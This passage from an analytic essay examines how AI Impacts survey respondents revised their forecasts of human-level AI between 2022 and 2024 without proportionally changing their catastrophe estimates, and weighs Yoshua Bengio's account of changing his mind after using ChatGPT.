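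Revised capability forecasts fit the researchers' answers best. In 2023, their expected dates for human-level AI moved much closer, while their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe did not change. A higher chance of powerful AI should raise the chance of a catastrophe, but AI Impacts asked about "future AI advances" without setting a deadline. A researcher who was already sure that human-level AI would come eventually, and now expects it in 2047 instead of 2060, therefore has no reason to raise their estimate.

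Even with a deadline, a large change in the forecast of capability would have only a small effect on the estimate of danger. The 2022 survey gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, and a straight line between those points passes through about 33% in 2047. The 2023 survey gave 50% for 2047. If a researcher thinks human-level AI has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe soon after it arrives, their estimate for a catastrophe by 2047 rises from about 1.7% to 2.5%.

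The change in the expected date can't alone explain why the median had doubled by December 2024, because the date had moved only another five years earlier and the estimate has no deadline. Researchers may have come to think that powerful AI would be more dangerous, perhaps because an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare. The doubling could also come from a different set of people answering and from the habit of choosing round numbers. The doubling is at least a problem for the prediction that harmless use reassures people, since many of these researchers must have used chatbots for two years without disaster by then.

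Bengio's testimony also points to capability, since trying ChatGPT led him to revise his forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. According to International Business Times, he said in a TED talk that it might be only a few years away. His account is good evidence of what he believes changed his mind, but he can't observe what he would have thought without the chatbot. The concerned forecasters who became less worried after GPT-4 gave equally sincere reasons for their change.

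These surveys do not show how the researchers learnt that AI had improved. One might have spent a weekend testing GPT-4, and another might have read a table of its exam results. If both had moved their date for human-level AI from 2060 to 2047 and left their catastrophe estimate at 5%, AI Impacts would have recorded the same answers from each.
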